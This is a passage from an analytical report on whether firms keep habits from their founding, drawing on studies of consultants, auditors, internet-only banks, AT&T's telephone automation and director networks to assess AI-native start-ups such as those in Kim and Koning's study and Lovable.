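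Suppose a consultant's next ten years consist of eight ordinary years, one rich year and one lean year. Someone hired in an ordinary year has habits that suit eight of the ten, while someone hired in a rich or lean year has habits that suit one. Tilcsik calls this the "curse of extremes".

The idea of fit also helps test whether differences in who was hired, rather than early experience, explain later performance. A company that needs staff quickly in a boom may accept weaker applicants, but those hires should then do worse in every later year. If they do relatively well when a boom returns, a fixed difference in ability can't explain it. Managers in a boom may still pick people who suit booms. Both companies retained their staff well, which reduces the risk that the records show only the employees who had adapted.

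Schoar and Zuo looked for a similar effect, but found that chief executives who started their careers in recessions performed no better in recessions than at other times. The two results may be compatible, since a firm's profits depend on much more than its chief executive. A board can also choose a chief executive to suit current conditions, whereas a consultant hired in a boom is already on the staff when the boom ends.

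The employees Tilcsik studied were also still at the company that had hired them. In *How does your early career imprint shape your future success*, Tilcsik says he does not yet know whether people carry these imprints to other organizations. He adds that moving to a very different kind of job can start another formative period, in which people again become receptive to new habits.

### Do people carry habits of checking?

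Refusing to approve a payment until someone has reviewed it is different from being thrifty or fast. The closest evidence on checking comes from auditors, the accountants who examine a company's books before investors rely on them. *Long-Term Impact of Economic Conditions on Auditors' Judgment*, by He, Kothari and colleagues, studied the partners in charge of audits. It combined auditors' personal information with records of the changes they had made to companies' accounts, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Economic Conditions Affect Auditors’ Judgment* (2018).

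Partners who started work during an economic downturn made such changes more often. When they made none, they were more likely to attach a reservation to their published opinion. Their clients were less likely to break the rules on financial reporting and disclosure.

The last finding makes worse clients an unlikely explanation for the extra corrections, because worse clients should break the rules more often and these broke them less. Unusually careful clients would explain the good conduct but not the extra corrections, while stricter checking explains both. It is less clear that the downturn taught these auditors to be strict. Auditing firms can hire more capable graduates when other jobs are scarce, and those graduates may find more errors throughout their careers.

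These studies are fairly direct evidence that some people check more strictly than others for years, and that the difference is related to when they started. Nobody in them learned their job with generative AI or had to review its output, so applying the results to AI-native firms is inference.

The inference needs care even for experienced people. A claims manager might spend fifteen years at Marlow Claims, the imaginary insurance office, and then join a start-up whose software settles 6,000 claims a day. At Marlow she could read 60 claims a day. If she still reads 60, she will see 1 per cent of the start-up's claims. To achieve the same purpose, she has to change the habit, for example by holding back every claim above a certain amount. Tilcsik's results suggest that people don't always adjust easily in this way.

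She also needs the authority to halt a payment, because scepticism alone won't stop it. She probably brings from Marlow an expectation that somebody should be able to stop the software. Whether the start-up gives anyone that power also depends on its founders, customers and regulators.

Not all older firms taught people to wait for approval. Baxter's young managers learned to run a foreign business with little preparation, which might well have made them impatient with needing someone else to approve their decisions. A start-up full of experienced people could have less human control than one full of beginners, if those people came from firms where the best managers acted on their own judgment and explained their decisions afterward.

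### When the supply of pre-AI experience runs out

AI-native firms hire disproportionately senior people, who learned their trade in pre-AI firms. This suggests that the first generation of AI-native firms may look safer than their employment model is. Their staff check the software's work because they learned to check people's work, or because they did the same work by hand and know where it goes wrong. A later generation of staff, with fewer junior posts to learn this in, might trust the output because they have never seen how it could be wrong.

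The change would come slowly. Suppose a start-up wants people with ten to twenty years' experience, and that 1,000 people a year used to enter the occupation. The table shows how many people would have that much experience if nobody left the occupation. It uses the end of 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, as the dividing line.

| End of year | When these people started work | Started before ChatGPT, if junior hiring stays level | Started before ChatGPT, if junior hiring halves after 2022 |
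|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2032 | 2013 to 2022 | 10,000 of 10,000 | 10,000 of 10,000 |
| 2037 | 2018 to 2027 | 5,000 of 10,000 | 5,000 of 7,500 |
| 2042 | 2023 to 2032 | 0 of 10,000 | 0 of 5,000 |

Until the end of 2032, such a start-up could fill every senior post with people who began work before ChatGPT. If firms cut junior jobs, these people will make up a larger share of the experienced workforce in 2037, because fewer newcomers will have joined it. The shortage comes later, when there are only half as many experienced people to hire. An AI-native firm that recruits only senior staff relies on other employers to train them, and it may not notice the problem until those employers have stopped training people too.

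The argument assumes that beginners now learn less about checking work than their predecessors did, which may not be true. A new employee in 1995 mostly produced work for others to check, while one who starts today may spend much of the first year checking what software has produced. That could be excellent training if somebody shows the beginner what a serious mistake looks like. Tilcsik describes research by Bill McEvily and colleagues, which found that when young lawyers had early contact with someone with a lot of practical knowledge, it influenced how they practised and managed firms much later. If mentors matter this much, a firm with two beginners and an attentive senior colleague may pass on better habits than a firm with fifty beginners and nobody watching them.

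The argument also assumes that experienced people don't change. Moving to an AI-native firm is a large change of job, so it may be one of Tilcsik's later formative periods, and a careful reviewer might pick up her new colleagues' habits within months. Her skill could also fade. If she no longer settles claims herself, she may still open every file from habit but miss what is wrong with it. In that case, firms would lose pre-AI judgment well before the people who once had it left the workforce.

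### Data that would test the argument

Researchers could test this by comparing people who started the same kind of job in the same year but with different access to AI. Comparing today's 25-year-olds with today's 45-year-olds would not settle it, because the older group has twenty more years of practice. An employer could give a randomly chosen half of its new recruits an AI system on their first day and give the rest the same system a year later. Two years after that, both groups would review the same AI-produced work, some of it containing errors the researchers planted.

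The researchers should record how much each person checks and how much each person finds. Suppose 10 of 100 claims contain a planted error. One reviewer opens all 100 and spots three errors. Another opens 50, which happen to contain five of the errors, and spots four. The first has the stronger habit of checking, but the second is better at spotting errors. A firm that counted only the claims opened would reward the first, even though the second caught more errors. The test should also include a claim that the reviewer has the power to block as a deadline approaches, since noticing a problem is easier than holding up other people's work.

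To find out whether the difference is a career imprint, the researchers would then have to follow people to other employers. Medical research offers a model. *Association of Regional Practice Environment Intensity and the Ability of Internists* began with 6,662 American doctors who had first taken their certification exam in internal medicine in 2002. About 72 per cent were practising in a different region from where they had trained. The study's main group was 2,714 of these doctors who had taken another exam nine to thirteen years after the first. Because they had moved, researchers could separate where they trained from where they worked later.

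To test this with AI, researchers would follow people who trained in different ways and later joined the same firm. If they still differed in what they checked and which errors they caught after several years there, the generational argument would have good support. If the difference disappeared within a few months, the firm's own rules would matter more than where its staff had learned to work. Skill loss needs a separate test, in which experienced people review the same kind of work before they start using AI and every year afterwards.

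## Firms founded before and after earlier technologies

Nobody will be able to see for years what AI-native firms keep from their founding, but the internet, the automatic telephone exchange and the passenger aeroplane are old enough to study. If imprinting is strong, firms founded before a technology should still use it less, or differently, long after it has become worthwhile for everyone. Other obstacles can cause the same delay, such as old equipment that still works, a business too small to cover the cost of the new technology, or regulation.

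### Banks founded for the internet

Banking has good data because American banks report their finances to regulators every quarter. In 1995 Wells Fargo gave its customers online access to their account statements, and Security First Network Bank opened as the first internet-only bank. Internet-only banks expected to attract customers from all over the country by saving the cost of branches and offering better interest rates.

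*The Performance of Internet-Based Business Models* (DeYoung, 2005) compared 12 internet-only banks with 644 banks that relied on branches. All opened between 1997 and 2000, so age can't explain the differences between them. The table also shows small banks that were at least ten years old and the eight internet-only banks that were still committed to the model after the data ended in 2001.

| Average | Older small banks | New branch banks | New internet-only banks | The eight that kept the model |
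|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Assets | $192m | $49m | $222m | $252m |
| Employees per $100m of assets | About 40 | About 50 | About 40 | About 30 |
| Pay and benefits per employee | $44,000 | $55,000 | $73,000 | $71,000 |
| Running costs, as a share of assets | 3.5% | 5.2% | 8.0% | 5.3% |
| Premises and equipment, as a share of assets | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Business loans, as a share of all loans | 20% | 27% | 7% | 4% |
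| Annual return on assets | 1.1% | −1.3% | −4.3% | −2.4% |

The internet-only banks spent more on premises and equipment, relative to their size, than the new branch banks, even though they had no branches to pay for. They also had to pay for websites, call centres and the advertising that a branch on a busy street provides. They had slightly fewer employees for their size, though this difference could be due to chance. They paid each employee about $18,000 more, which suggests that they needed more highly skilled people.

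The two kinds of bank also lent differently. A branch manager can get to know a restaurant owner and judge whether the restaurant will last. Internet-only banks were better suited to automated credit scoring, in which software estimates risk from an applicant's financial details. Automated scoring works well for mortgages and credit cards but badly for small businesses, so internet-only banks made few business loans.

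The eight banks that kept the model did better, mainly because they controlled their costs. But banks that are losing money have more reason to abandon their model, so those that keep it will look better even if the model is poor. Of the other four, one sold itself to a branch bank, one liquidated, and two gave up the internet-only strategy but continued in some form. The imprint was not very durable, since a third of the banks abandoned the model within a few years.

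DeYoung also asked whether the internet-only banks would catch up as they gained experience or as they grew. Their disadvantage shrank as they grew, but there was little evidence that they learned faster than branch banks of the same size. This is consistent with larger banks spreading their fixed costs over more assets. For example, if a website, a call centre and advertising cost $4 million a year, that is 8 per cent of the assets of a $50 million bank but only 1 per cent of the assets of a $400 million bank.

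Growth may also make an internet bank less distinctive. *The impact of scale effects on the prevailing internet-based banking model* found that as the leading American internet bank grew, its financial performance moved closer to that of traditional banks, but some of its competitive advantages weakened.

A bank's founding date alone was a poor predictor of which model it would use. In mid-2001 regulators counted only 23 banks that operated mainly through the internet, while DeYoung found 644 branch banks that had opened in American cities since 1997. Nearly all the founders who could have built a bank around the internet chose branches. A company can therefore be founded after a technology arrives without being built around it, and one that opened in 2024 is not AI-native just because ChatGPT already existed.

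### How older banks went online

By the end of 2001, about half of nationally chartered American banks let customers make transactions online. Most had added a website to their branches. Customers could pay bills and check balances online, while branch staff kept the work that needed a conversation, such as lending to small businesses. Only about 10 of 1,121 transactional banking websites belonged to pure internet banks, which held about 0.05 per cent of loans and deposits, according to an early count in American Banker's *Ranking Branchless Banks*.

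Older banks went online at different speeds. DeYoung cites research by Furst, Lang and Nolle, who found that the banks offering internet services in 1998 tended to be large, urban and well run, and to spend heavily on branches. Size and good management therefore explain at least part of which banks went online first. To test for imprinting, we would need to know whether banks founded earlier went online later than equally large and well-run banks founded more recently. DeYoung could not check this because regulators did not systematically record which branch banks had websites or when they set them up.

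Some older banks instead set up a separate unit or bought an internet bank. Bank One launched WingspanBank.com under separate management in mid-1999 and absorbed it into the main bank two years later. Royal Bank of Canada bought Security First in 1998 and at first kept it internet-only. In 2001 it broke up Security First and sold the customers' transaction accounts to Centura, a branch bank it also owned. Both experiments ended within three years, but they ended during the collapse of the dot-com boom, so they don't show that separate units generally fail.

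More recent figures from Europe look similar. Garcia, Grodzicki and Radulova (2025), in *Digital banking*, identified about 60 digital-only banks in the euro area, with 3.9 per cent of total bank assets in 2024, up from 3.1 per cent in 2019. Their median return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' capital) was 7.0 per cent, compared with 9.9 per cent at traditional banks. Relative to their assets, they spent three times as much as traditional banks on marketing and about the same on property, because they were too small to gain much from having no branches.

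Seven of these banks are subsidiaries of traditional banks, so older firms still use separate units. These subsidiaries place a sizeable part of their assets with other banks in their group. They seem to be partly a way for an old bank to collect deposits online without changing how it lends.

Counts of digital banks vary between analyses. Cyprus Mail's *Digital banks are reshaping monetary policy transmission says ECB analyst* (2026) describes another analysis that covered more than 170 digital banks in the euro area between 2016 and 2025. It covered a longer period, included wholesale banks, and probably used a looser definition. It also found that digital banks were smaller than traditional ones and had a modest share of the market.

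Poor results may also reflect a firm's youth. Only two of the six digital banks licensed in the Philippines in 2021 made a profit in 2024, according to BusinessWorld's *Digital banks face profitability concerns with new players to intensify competition*. The central bank attributes the losses mostly to growth, not to a weakness in the business model. If it is right, the difference in results between these banks and century-old rivals reflects age more than founding technology.

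Regulation also slowed the internet-only banks. American regulators required them to hold more capital, and some of the banks' executives complained of slow approvals and close supervision. Branches brought in customers and business loans that websites could not easily replace, and older banks could use the internet while keeping their branches. The survival of branches is therefore not a clear case of imprinting.

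### Why AT&T kept its telephone operators

AT&T, which dominated the American telephone industry for a century, had a harder time because it couldn't simply add the new technology to the old. In 1889 Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented a machine that connected telephone calls without an operator. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and closed its last manual exchange in 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) used company archives, newspapers and census records to find out why the change took so long.

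For much of the early delay, automatic equipment wasn't good enough. AT&T tested it in the early 1900s and found no real savings or improvement in service. The company waited until 1917 to recommend that its regional subsidiaries use the equipment in large cities. Its engineers expected the change to reduce the number of operators needed by 70 to 80 per cent.

By then AT&T had spent forty years building its business around operators. Callers gave the operator an exchange name and a four-digit number. She connected the call, timed it, wrote the billing ticket and helped if something went wrong, so replacing her meant changing many other things.

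| Part of the business | With an operator | With a dial |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone numbers | The caller said the exchange's name | The caller dialled letters from the name |
| Equipment | Telephones without dials, manual switchboards | New telephones, rewired exchanges and sometimes new buildings |
| Billing and help | The operator timed calls and dealt with problems | Other staff and new procedures took over |
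| Customers | They asked for a number | They had to learn to dial |
| Costs and prices | Wages rose with the number of calls | More of the cost was fixed, and new prices needed regulators' approval |

A detail as small as telephone numbering could block the whole change. A dial had ten positions for digits, but numbers in large cities began with the name of an exchange. AT&T solved this by printing letters beside the digits, so a caller could dial the first three letters of the name.

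Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to explain why changing one task at a time may not pay. Each activity combines a task of its own, such as billing, with a central task that all activities share, such as connecting calls. Both can be manual or automated. The cost of an activity is:

1 − (α/2 × number of the two tasks automated) − (β if both use the same technology)

Suppose α, the saving from automating both tasks, is 0.20, and β, the benefit of having them match, is 0.15. With both tasks manual, the activity costs 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. Automating only the connecting of calls saves 0.10 but loses the 0.15 benefit of matching, so the cost rises to 0.90. Automating both tasks lowers it to 0.65. In this example, a manager who tried the machine without changing anything else would conclude that it raised costs, even if the machine were free.

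The model describes the problem clearly, but it doesn't measure how large β was at AT&T. The company's records show that many things had to change together, but not how many years each added to the delay.

### Large cities first

AT&T still had manual exchanges almost sixty years after it began installing dials, and the main reason was probably their size. The number of possible connections among Q subscribers is:

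Q × (Q − 1) / 2

A town with 100 telephone subscribers has 4,950 possible connections, while a city with 45,000 has more than a billion. Large cities therefore needed more operators, better training for them and more complicated switchboards, while a village could manage with very few operators. Feigenbaum and Gross compared about 3,000 cities and found that the largest were far more likely to have an automatic exchange by 1940.

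| City's rank by population in 1910 | Share with at least one automatic exchange by 1940 |
|---|---:|
| 1 to 50 | 98% |
| 51 to 100 | 79% |
| 101 to 500 | 31% |
| All smaller cities in the study | 7% |

Imprinting does not easily explain this pattern, because the large and small exchanges belonged to the same system and had developed around the same way of working. The difference must have come from the places themselves, and size is the obvious candidate. The last manual exchange was on Santa Catalina, an island off California with about 2,000 residents.

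Independent telephone companies were an exception. Thousands of them entered the market after Bell's original patents expired in 1894, and independents adopted Strowger's machine before AT&T did, especially in small rural exchanges. An imprinting theory would predict this, since these firms were founded after the machine was invented and AT&T was founded before. But only a handful adopted it at first, and rural companies had a practical reason to want it because they struggled to staff a switchboard day and night.

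The other ordinary explanations are weaker. AT&T had plenty of capital and made its own equipment, so it did not depend on an outside supplier. Regulators limited its profits to a return on its investment. This encouraged AT&T to buy machines, because it could use the expense to justify higher prices, although the limit could in principle also have reduced its incentive to cut costs. Lack of competition may have mattered, but Feigenbaum and Gross point out that competitors would also have divided the market into smaller networks, for which automation was less profitable.

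State-owned telephone services in other countries were just as slow. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, while Australia took from 1912 to 1991. This suggests that nothing peculiar to AT&T caused the delay. But it doesn't rule out imprinting, because the British and Australian services had probably also grown up around operators.

AT&T's early delay looks most like path dependence. Its founders used operators because they had no alternative, and each billing system, directory and building the company added made operators harder to replace. A better test of imprinting would compare exchanges that AT&T opened after 1919 with older exchanges of the same size. If the new exchanges usually started with dials while the old ones stayed manual for decades, then founding conditions mattered, though the cost of replacing working equipment would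 still explain part of the difference.

Feigenbaum and Gross compared smaller cities before and after they switched to dial with cities that had not yet switched. The number of operators fell by about 36 per cent. (They report nearly 50 per cent, but their estimate of −0.443 is on a log scale, and e^−0.443 is 0.64.) The remaining operators handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, and they were older on average. The number of managers rose slightly, so each manager had fewer workers to supervise.

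In *Answering the Call of Automation*, a companion paper, Feigenbaum and Gross found that a decade later, people who had already been working as operators were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work. Later generations of young women found other jobs, so their overall employment did not fall.

### Company boards and air travel

Equipment and scale matter much less for company boards. Two companies are linked when the same person sits on both boards, and a city's network of directors is local if most of these links are between companies in that city. Christopher Marquis found that business communities established before air travel kept networks that were more local than those of communities established after it.

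The likely reason is travel time. In 1920, a director from San Francisco would have spent days on a train to attend each board meeting of a Cleveland bank, so the bank would have done better to choose the owner of a nearby steelworks. Once directors could fly, distance mattered much less. If the bank's successors still chose their directors from around Cleveland in 1990, they were following a pattern that suited the train travel of 1920.

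This is better evidence of imprinting than the banks or telephone exchanges provide. A company can appoint a director from another city whenever a seat becomes free, without buying new machinery, so neither sunk equipment nor the scale constraints that held back small telephone exchanges can explain the delay. The feature also matches a particular condition of the founding period, which inertia alone would not explain.

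Other explanations are possible. Older business communities may have more large companies, and so more suitable directors nearby. The old pattern may also persist partly because local directors are still useful, since they know the area's customers and politicians. A fair comparison needs cities with similar industries and similar numbers of large companies.

The imprint here also belongs to a community rather than a single firm. Directors recommend people they know, so a company founded in an old business city in 1980 could end up with a local board even though air travel already existed when it was founded. Its founding date would then be misleading. A start-up built around AI could likewise pick up older habits of control from the investors, customers and directors around it.

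### How AI differs from websites and switchboards

AI may spread through older firms faster than automatic switching did. AT&T had to buy machines for each exchange, and a village exchange could not spread that cost over many calls. Companies usually rent AI and pay for what they use, so a business with ten employees can have the same model as one with 10,000. They also need little new equipment, because the provider owns the computers. The gap in automatic switching between large and small cities in 1940 is therefore a poor guide to how AI will spread among large and small companies.

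A firm that rents new technology still has to change the tasks around it. Suppose Marlow Claims, the imaginary insurance office, rents software that can settle a claim in seconds. Its insurers still send claims in weekly batches, its accounts department needs two signatures before it pays, and its complaints staff expect to speak to the person who made the decision. Marlow can start using the software in an afternoon and still take years to benefit much from it. A new firm could design all these steps together, giving it an advantage even if both firms pay the same price for the software.

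The biggest difference between AI and earlier technologies is that AI can do managerial work. A telephone switch connected whatever number the caller dialled, and people still ran the exchange. AI can also assign tasks, check results and approve spending, so adopting it can change who makes decisions as well as who does the work. The closest precedent here is credit scoring at the internet-only banks, where software assessed whether applicants should get a loan. DeYoung measured those banks' loans, costs and profits, but not whether staff could overrule the software.

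## Start-ups built around AI since 2020

Researchers can already compare AI-native firms, those built around AI from the start, with other start-ups of the same age, much as DeYoung compared internet-only banks with new branch banks. In *AI-Native Firms* (2026), Kim and Koning did this for American companies that first received investor backing between 2020 and 2024.

### How the study sorted the firms

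The main sample comes from Y Combinator, a Californian programme that invests in very young companies and coaches their founders in groups called batches. Antoine Buteau's *The Rise of the AI-Native Firm*, a detailed summary of the paper, reports that 990 of the 2,891 start-ups in the batches from winter 2020 to autumn 2024 (34 per cent) had publicly tagged themselves as AI companies. The other 1,901 served as the comparison group. Even in this programme, about two-thirds of the start-ups did not present themselves as AI companies, so the founding date is as poor a guide here as it was for internet banks.

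The second sample covers tens of thousands of companies in PitchBook, a database of venture-capital deals. Kim and Koning trained software to estimate how likely each company was to be an AI company, based on its description. The software would score a randomly chosen AI company higher than a randomly chosen non-AI company 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Kim and Koning linked both samples to staff records as of January 2025 from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, which include employees' jobs and seniority. They found a match for 2,233 of the Y Combinator firms, or 77 per cent. The unmatched firms may well include many of the smallest, since a firm with two founders and no staff leaves few traces in such data.

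### Smaller teams with more senior people

The table compares AI-native firms with other start-ups in the same industry and cohort. The figures come from the Y Combinator sample except where it names PitchBook, and some of them come from Buteau's summary and from the trade-press report HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*

| Feature | AI-native firms, compared with others |
|---|---|
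| Employees | 25% fewer (PitchBook: 12% fewer) |
| Engineers, as a share of staff | 13% greater, or about 5 percentage points |
| Entry-level workers, as a share of staff | About 15% lower, or about 4 percentage points |
| Senior workers, as a share of staff | About 20% higher |
| Managers, as a share of staff | About 15% lower |
| Levels of seniority | Half a level fewer |
| Total funding and valuation | Comparable |
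| Funding per employee | About 20% more |

AI-native start-ups have a greater share of engineers, but not necessarily more engineers, because their teams are smaller. The published differences imply that about 38 per cent of staff at the other start-ups were engineers and about 27 per cent were in entry-level jobs. An ordinary start-up with 40 employees would therefore have about 15 engineers and 11 entry-level staff, while an AI-native one with 30 employees would have 13 and 7. That is about a third fewer entry-level jobs per firm, which matters if the next generation of reviewers has to learn the work in those jobs.

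Some accounts of the study report a much larger gap. According to HCAMag, the average AI start-up in the Y Combinator sample had about 13 workers and the average non-AI start-up 42, a difference of nearly 70 per cent. Most of that difference disappears among firms in the same industry and cohort. AI companies are more common in the later batches, and a firm from the autumn 2024 batch had barely had time to hire by January 2025.

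The 12 per cent gap in the PitchBook sample may be smaller than the Y Combinator gap partly because the software put some firms in the wrong group. Suppose there are equal numbers of AI-native and other firms, with 75 and 100 employees on average, and the software misplaces a quarter of each. The group labelled AI-native would average about 81 employees and the other group about 94. The measured gap would be 13 per cent instead of the true 25. Self-labelling could also shrink the measured gap in the Y Combinator sample, since founders have a reason to call an ordinary software company an AI company when investors are keen on AI. The gap may also really be smaller outside Y Combinator.

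The difference in hierarchy is hard to separate from the difference in size. Kim and Koning counted how many of seven seniority levels each firm's staff covered. BNP Paribas Fortis' *AI First companies* puts the median at three levels for AI-native firms and four for the others. But a firm of five people will usually have fewer levels than a firm of fifty. The count also doesn't record who reports to whom, or whether anyone can stop what the firm's software does, so it doesn't measure human control.

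Valuations reflect investors' judgements more than productivity. In the PitchBook sample, value per employee was 76 per cent higher at AI companies. If valuations were equal, having 12 per cent fewer employees would make value per employee only about 14 per cent higher (1 ÷ 0.88 = 1.14). Unless the firms with known valuations were unusual, the rest of the difference must come from investors paying more for AI companies, and those prices could fall.

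Investors also decided which firms could enter the study. Burleigh (2026), in *Tech used to be a mecca for young talent*, reports that the AI-native firms were concentrated in Silicon Valley and that their employees were more often men, had more advanced degrees and came from more prestigious employers and universities. Building around AI may call for such people. It is also possible that investors trust a very small team only when its members have had impressive careers, in which case less favoured founders may be building quite different AI-native firms.

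None of this yet shows imprinting. Both groups were founded in the same years, so the difference between them comes from what they chose to build, not when they started. Buteau reports that the gap in size lasted for at least three years after firms left the programme. But a firm that had been out for three years by January 2025 must have left by January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release. The evidence covering the longest period therefore comes from AI companies that began with much weaker AI, and it doesn't follow any firm through a change that gave it a reason to reorganize.

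### Using AI at work and selling AI

Kim and Koning propose two ways AI could make a firm smaller. In the process channel, employees use AI to do their jobs faster. In the product channel, the firm builds AI into what it sells, so the product does work that employees would otherwise do for the customer.

FazeShift, one of their examples, collects money that businesses are owed. If a customer owes $10,000 and pays $9,400, somebody has to work out whether the customer made a mistake, deducted something for damaged goods or deliberately underpaid. A company with thirty analysts could use AI through the process channel, giving each analyst a chatbot to draft emails and search records, but it would still need more analysts as it won more customers. FazeShift's software agents match the payments, chase the missing money and handle the exceptions themselves. According to Meyer's *The Org Chart Lean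 Spent Decades Flattening, AI Just Skipped*, FazeShift has ten employees.

To measure the process channel, Kim and Koning searched job advertisements for the names of AI tools such as ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. AI-native firms mentioned these tools about 2.6 times as often as other firms. Firms that mentioned them were not clearly smaller once Kim and Koning controlled for other differences, but firms that built AI into their products had about ten fewer employees than similar firms.

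This evidence supports the product channel more strongly than it counts against the process channel. Job advertisements are a crude measure of how people work, since a firm may use Copilot every day and never mention it. Marginal Revolution's *AI-Native Firms* (2026) points out that the results also predate the newest tools, and an agent that can finish a day's programming may change staffing more than a chatbot that suggests the next line.

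The largest differences were in services such as health care, tutoring and customer support, where AI-native firms had about 70 per cent fewer employees than their peers. Meyer repeats the paper's comparison between Legion Health, an AI psychiatry company with 28 employees, and Intellect, a mental health company with 446 employees and a network of human therapists. The headcounts alone don't show how many patients each company treats or how long it has been hiring. AI is also not the only reason for the gap, since companies that sell software have long needed fewer people than companies that sell hours of someone's time. Finding out what AI adds would require comparing an AI tutoring company with one that sells older software, as well as with one that employs tutors.

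If the product channel is the main explanation, an AI-native firm is small because that size suits what it sells today. The firm should then start hiring if its product changes or its customers begin to demand more help from people. Under imprinting, it would stay small even then.

### The advice founders now receive

A founder may also start with a view about how many people a company should have, whatever it sells. Y Combinator now teaches such a view. In its *How To Build A Company With AI From The Ground Up*, also released in April 2026 as the podcast episode *The Playbook For Building An AI Native Company*, partner Diana Hu tells founders to treat AI as the system the whole company runs on.

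Hu's first instruction is to write everything down, or have software do it. The company should record its meetings, keep private messages and emails to a minimum, and put its sales, hiring and engineering data where AI agents can read them. An agent with access to all this can compare what the engineers built last month with what customers asked for, then propose a plan for the next month. In an older company, managers would gather that information from their teams and pass it up. Hu thinks a company searchable in this way should have "almost no human middleware", meaning managers and coordinators who carry information between other people.

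She takes from Jack Dorsey, head of the payments company Block, a scheme in which three kinds of people remain. Most employees make things themselves, including those in sales and support. Others are each responsible for one result, such as keeping a group of customers. The founder leads by example and keeps building. When the company needs to do more, it should buy more computing power before it hires.

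Hu presents no data to support her figures for the benefits. She says she has seen teams halve their planning cycle and get nearly ten times as much done, and she expects start-ups to work a thousand times faster than established companies. Y Combinator invests in many companies that sell AI products, so it stands to gain if founders take her advice.

Many founders will hear Hu's advice, though. Tan (2026), in *Diana Hu Is YC's Newest Managing Partner*, counts nearly 230 companies that she has worked with. Advice of this general kind does change what founders do. *Mapping AI into Production* describes a field experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups, in which firms that were told how others had reorganized their work around AI found 44 per cent more uses for it than the rest. The experiment concerned uses of AI, not employment models, so it is only indirect evidence that founders would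 copy Hu's model.

The talk can't explain what Kim and Koning found, because it came out more than a year after the date of their staff records. It also goes well beyond what those firms were doing. Their share of managers was about 15 per cent lower than at other start-ups, so they still had a good deal of human middleware.

### How the advice fits SPEC's three dimensions

Hu's advice covers attachment, selection and control unevenly.

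| Dimension | What the advice asks for | Nearest SPEC answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment | Almost nothing | None |
| Selection | People who can build things with AI at once | Skills |
| Control | One person responsible for each result, and software that tracks all the work | Direct oversight, but not by a person |

Selection is the easiest part of these start-ups' employment models to classify. Some founders already hire and fire people based on how well they use AI. The Star's *Built to stay small* (2025) reports that Shortwave, which makes AI tools for email, went from 15 employees to six after parting with people whose use of AI wasn't good enough. The preference for senior staff in Kim and Koning's data also suggests that firms want skills they can use immediately.

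Hu doesn't discuss why employees would stay. Interesting work could be a reason, and so could money, since these firms have more funding per employee. In SPEC, firms that hired for skills and controlled people closely could be autocracies or another type, depending on why employees stayed. Two founders could therefore follow Hu's advice exactly and run quite different companies.

SPEC's categories fit the firm worst on control, where none of the four options quite describes it. Employees work without direct supervision and decide for themselves how to get their results, as in SPEC's engineering type. But software reads their messages, transcribes their meetings and checks their finished work, which is closer oversight than the owner of a circuit-board workshop could manage by walking the floor.

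A researcher who applied SPEC's rules to such a founder would probably miss what is new. SPEC classified unclear answers as Engineering by default, so many AI-native firms would end up in the most common of its five types. The AI start-ups in Kim and Koning's sample averaged 13 workers, and many would have fallen below SPEC's minimum size.

A more basic difficulty is that SPEC asked how a firm controls people. Under Hu's plan, people describe the software they want and write tests for it, and agents write the code and revise it until it passes. The founder has to decide how to direct the agents, when to hire a person, and who, if anyone, reviews the agents' work. A new version of SPEC would need to ask about each decision separately.

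### Lovable's growth from 45 employees

Lovable, a Swedish company, lets people build software by describing what they want in ordinary language. It launched in November 2024 and became a favourite example of how much a small team can do with AI. Eight months later it had 45 full-time employees and annual recurring revenue of $100 million, according to Heim (2025), in *Eight months in, Swedish unicorn Lovable crosses the $100M ARR milestone*. (Annual recurring revenue is what current subscriptions would bring in over a year if nobody joined or left.)

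Lovable already had 14 open positions by Heim's count, and Tech.eu's *Lovable becomes Europe's latest unicorn, following $200M funding round* (2025) reported that the company would spend part of its new funding on a larger team. The business site Founded gives the later revenue figures and cites a TechCrunch report for the headcount of 146 in March 2026. The year-end plan comes from Reuters' *Vibe-coding startup Lovable raises $400 million at $13.3 billion valuation* (2026).

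| Date | Annual recurring revenue | Employees | Revenue per employee |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| July 2025 | $100m | 45 | $2.2m |
| February to March 2026 | $400m | 146 | $2.7m |
| August 2026 | About $600m | Not given | – |
| End of 2026, planned | Not given | About 450 | – |

Lovable had only a few dozen employees for a short time. If it carries out the plan, it will have ten times as many employees as it had seventeen months earlier.

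High revenue per employee might last longer. To match its early 2026 ratio with 450 employees, Lovable would need about $1.2 billion in revenue, roughly double what it expected to have in August. It has grown fast enough before for that to be possible.

The headcounts are uncertain. Ontargetish's *Lovable hits $400M ARR with 197 people* gives 197 employees for about the same time as the figure of 146, which would mean that revenue per employee had fallen slightly since July 2025 instead of rising. The Next Web still gave 146 in June 2026, when revenue had reached $500 million, but that number was probably out of date. Some business databases list 871 people or more, which Valhalla AI Launchpad Nordic's *Key facts about Lovable* attributes to contractors and staff from partner agencies. If that is right, Lovable's headcount leaves out a large part of its workforce.

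Founders have a reason to keep their official headcount low. According to MIT Sloan, many entrepreneurs and investors now judge AI start-ups by recurring revenue per full-time employee. A firm can improve that ratio by replacing employees with contractors or more AI, without becoming cheaper to run. Walker (2026) writes in *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever* that AI-native start-ups are spending as much as ever or more, because their payroll savings go on tokens, the units of text that AI providers charge for.

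Lovable's reasons for hiring fit the product channel. Reuters reports that the company is recruiting most heavily in machine learning, product, infrastructure and security. In *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026), Lovable claims to have users at nearly two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies and promises to keep improving security, permissions and reliability. Big customers demand all three, and Lovable apparently needs people to provide them. Expansion abroad may also add jobs. Teo (2026) notes in *AI-native companies are testing a leaner model of scale* that entering new countries has generally meant hiring there, and Lovable has begun recruiting in London and several American cities.

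The arithmetic behind such growth is simple:

number of employees = revenue ÷ revenue per employee

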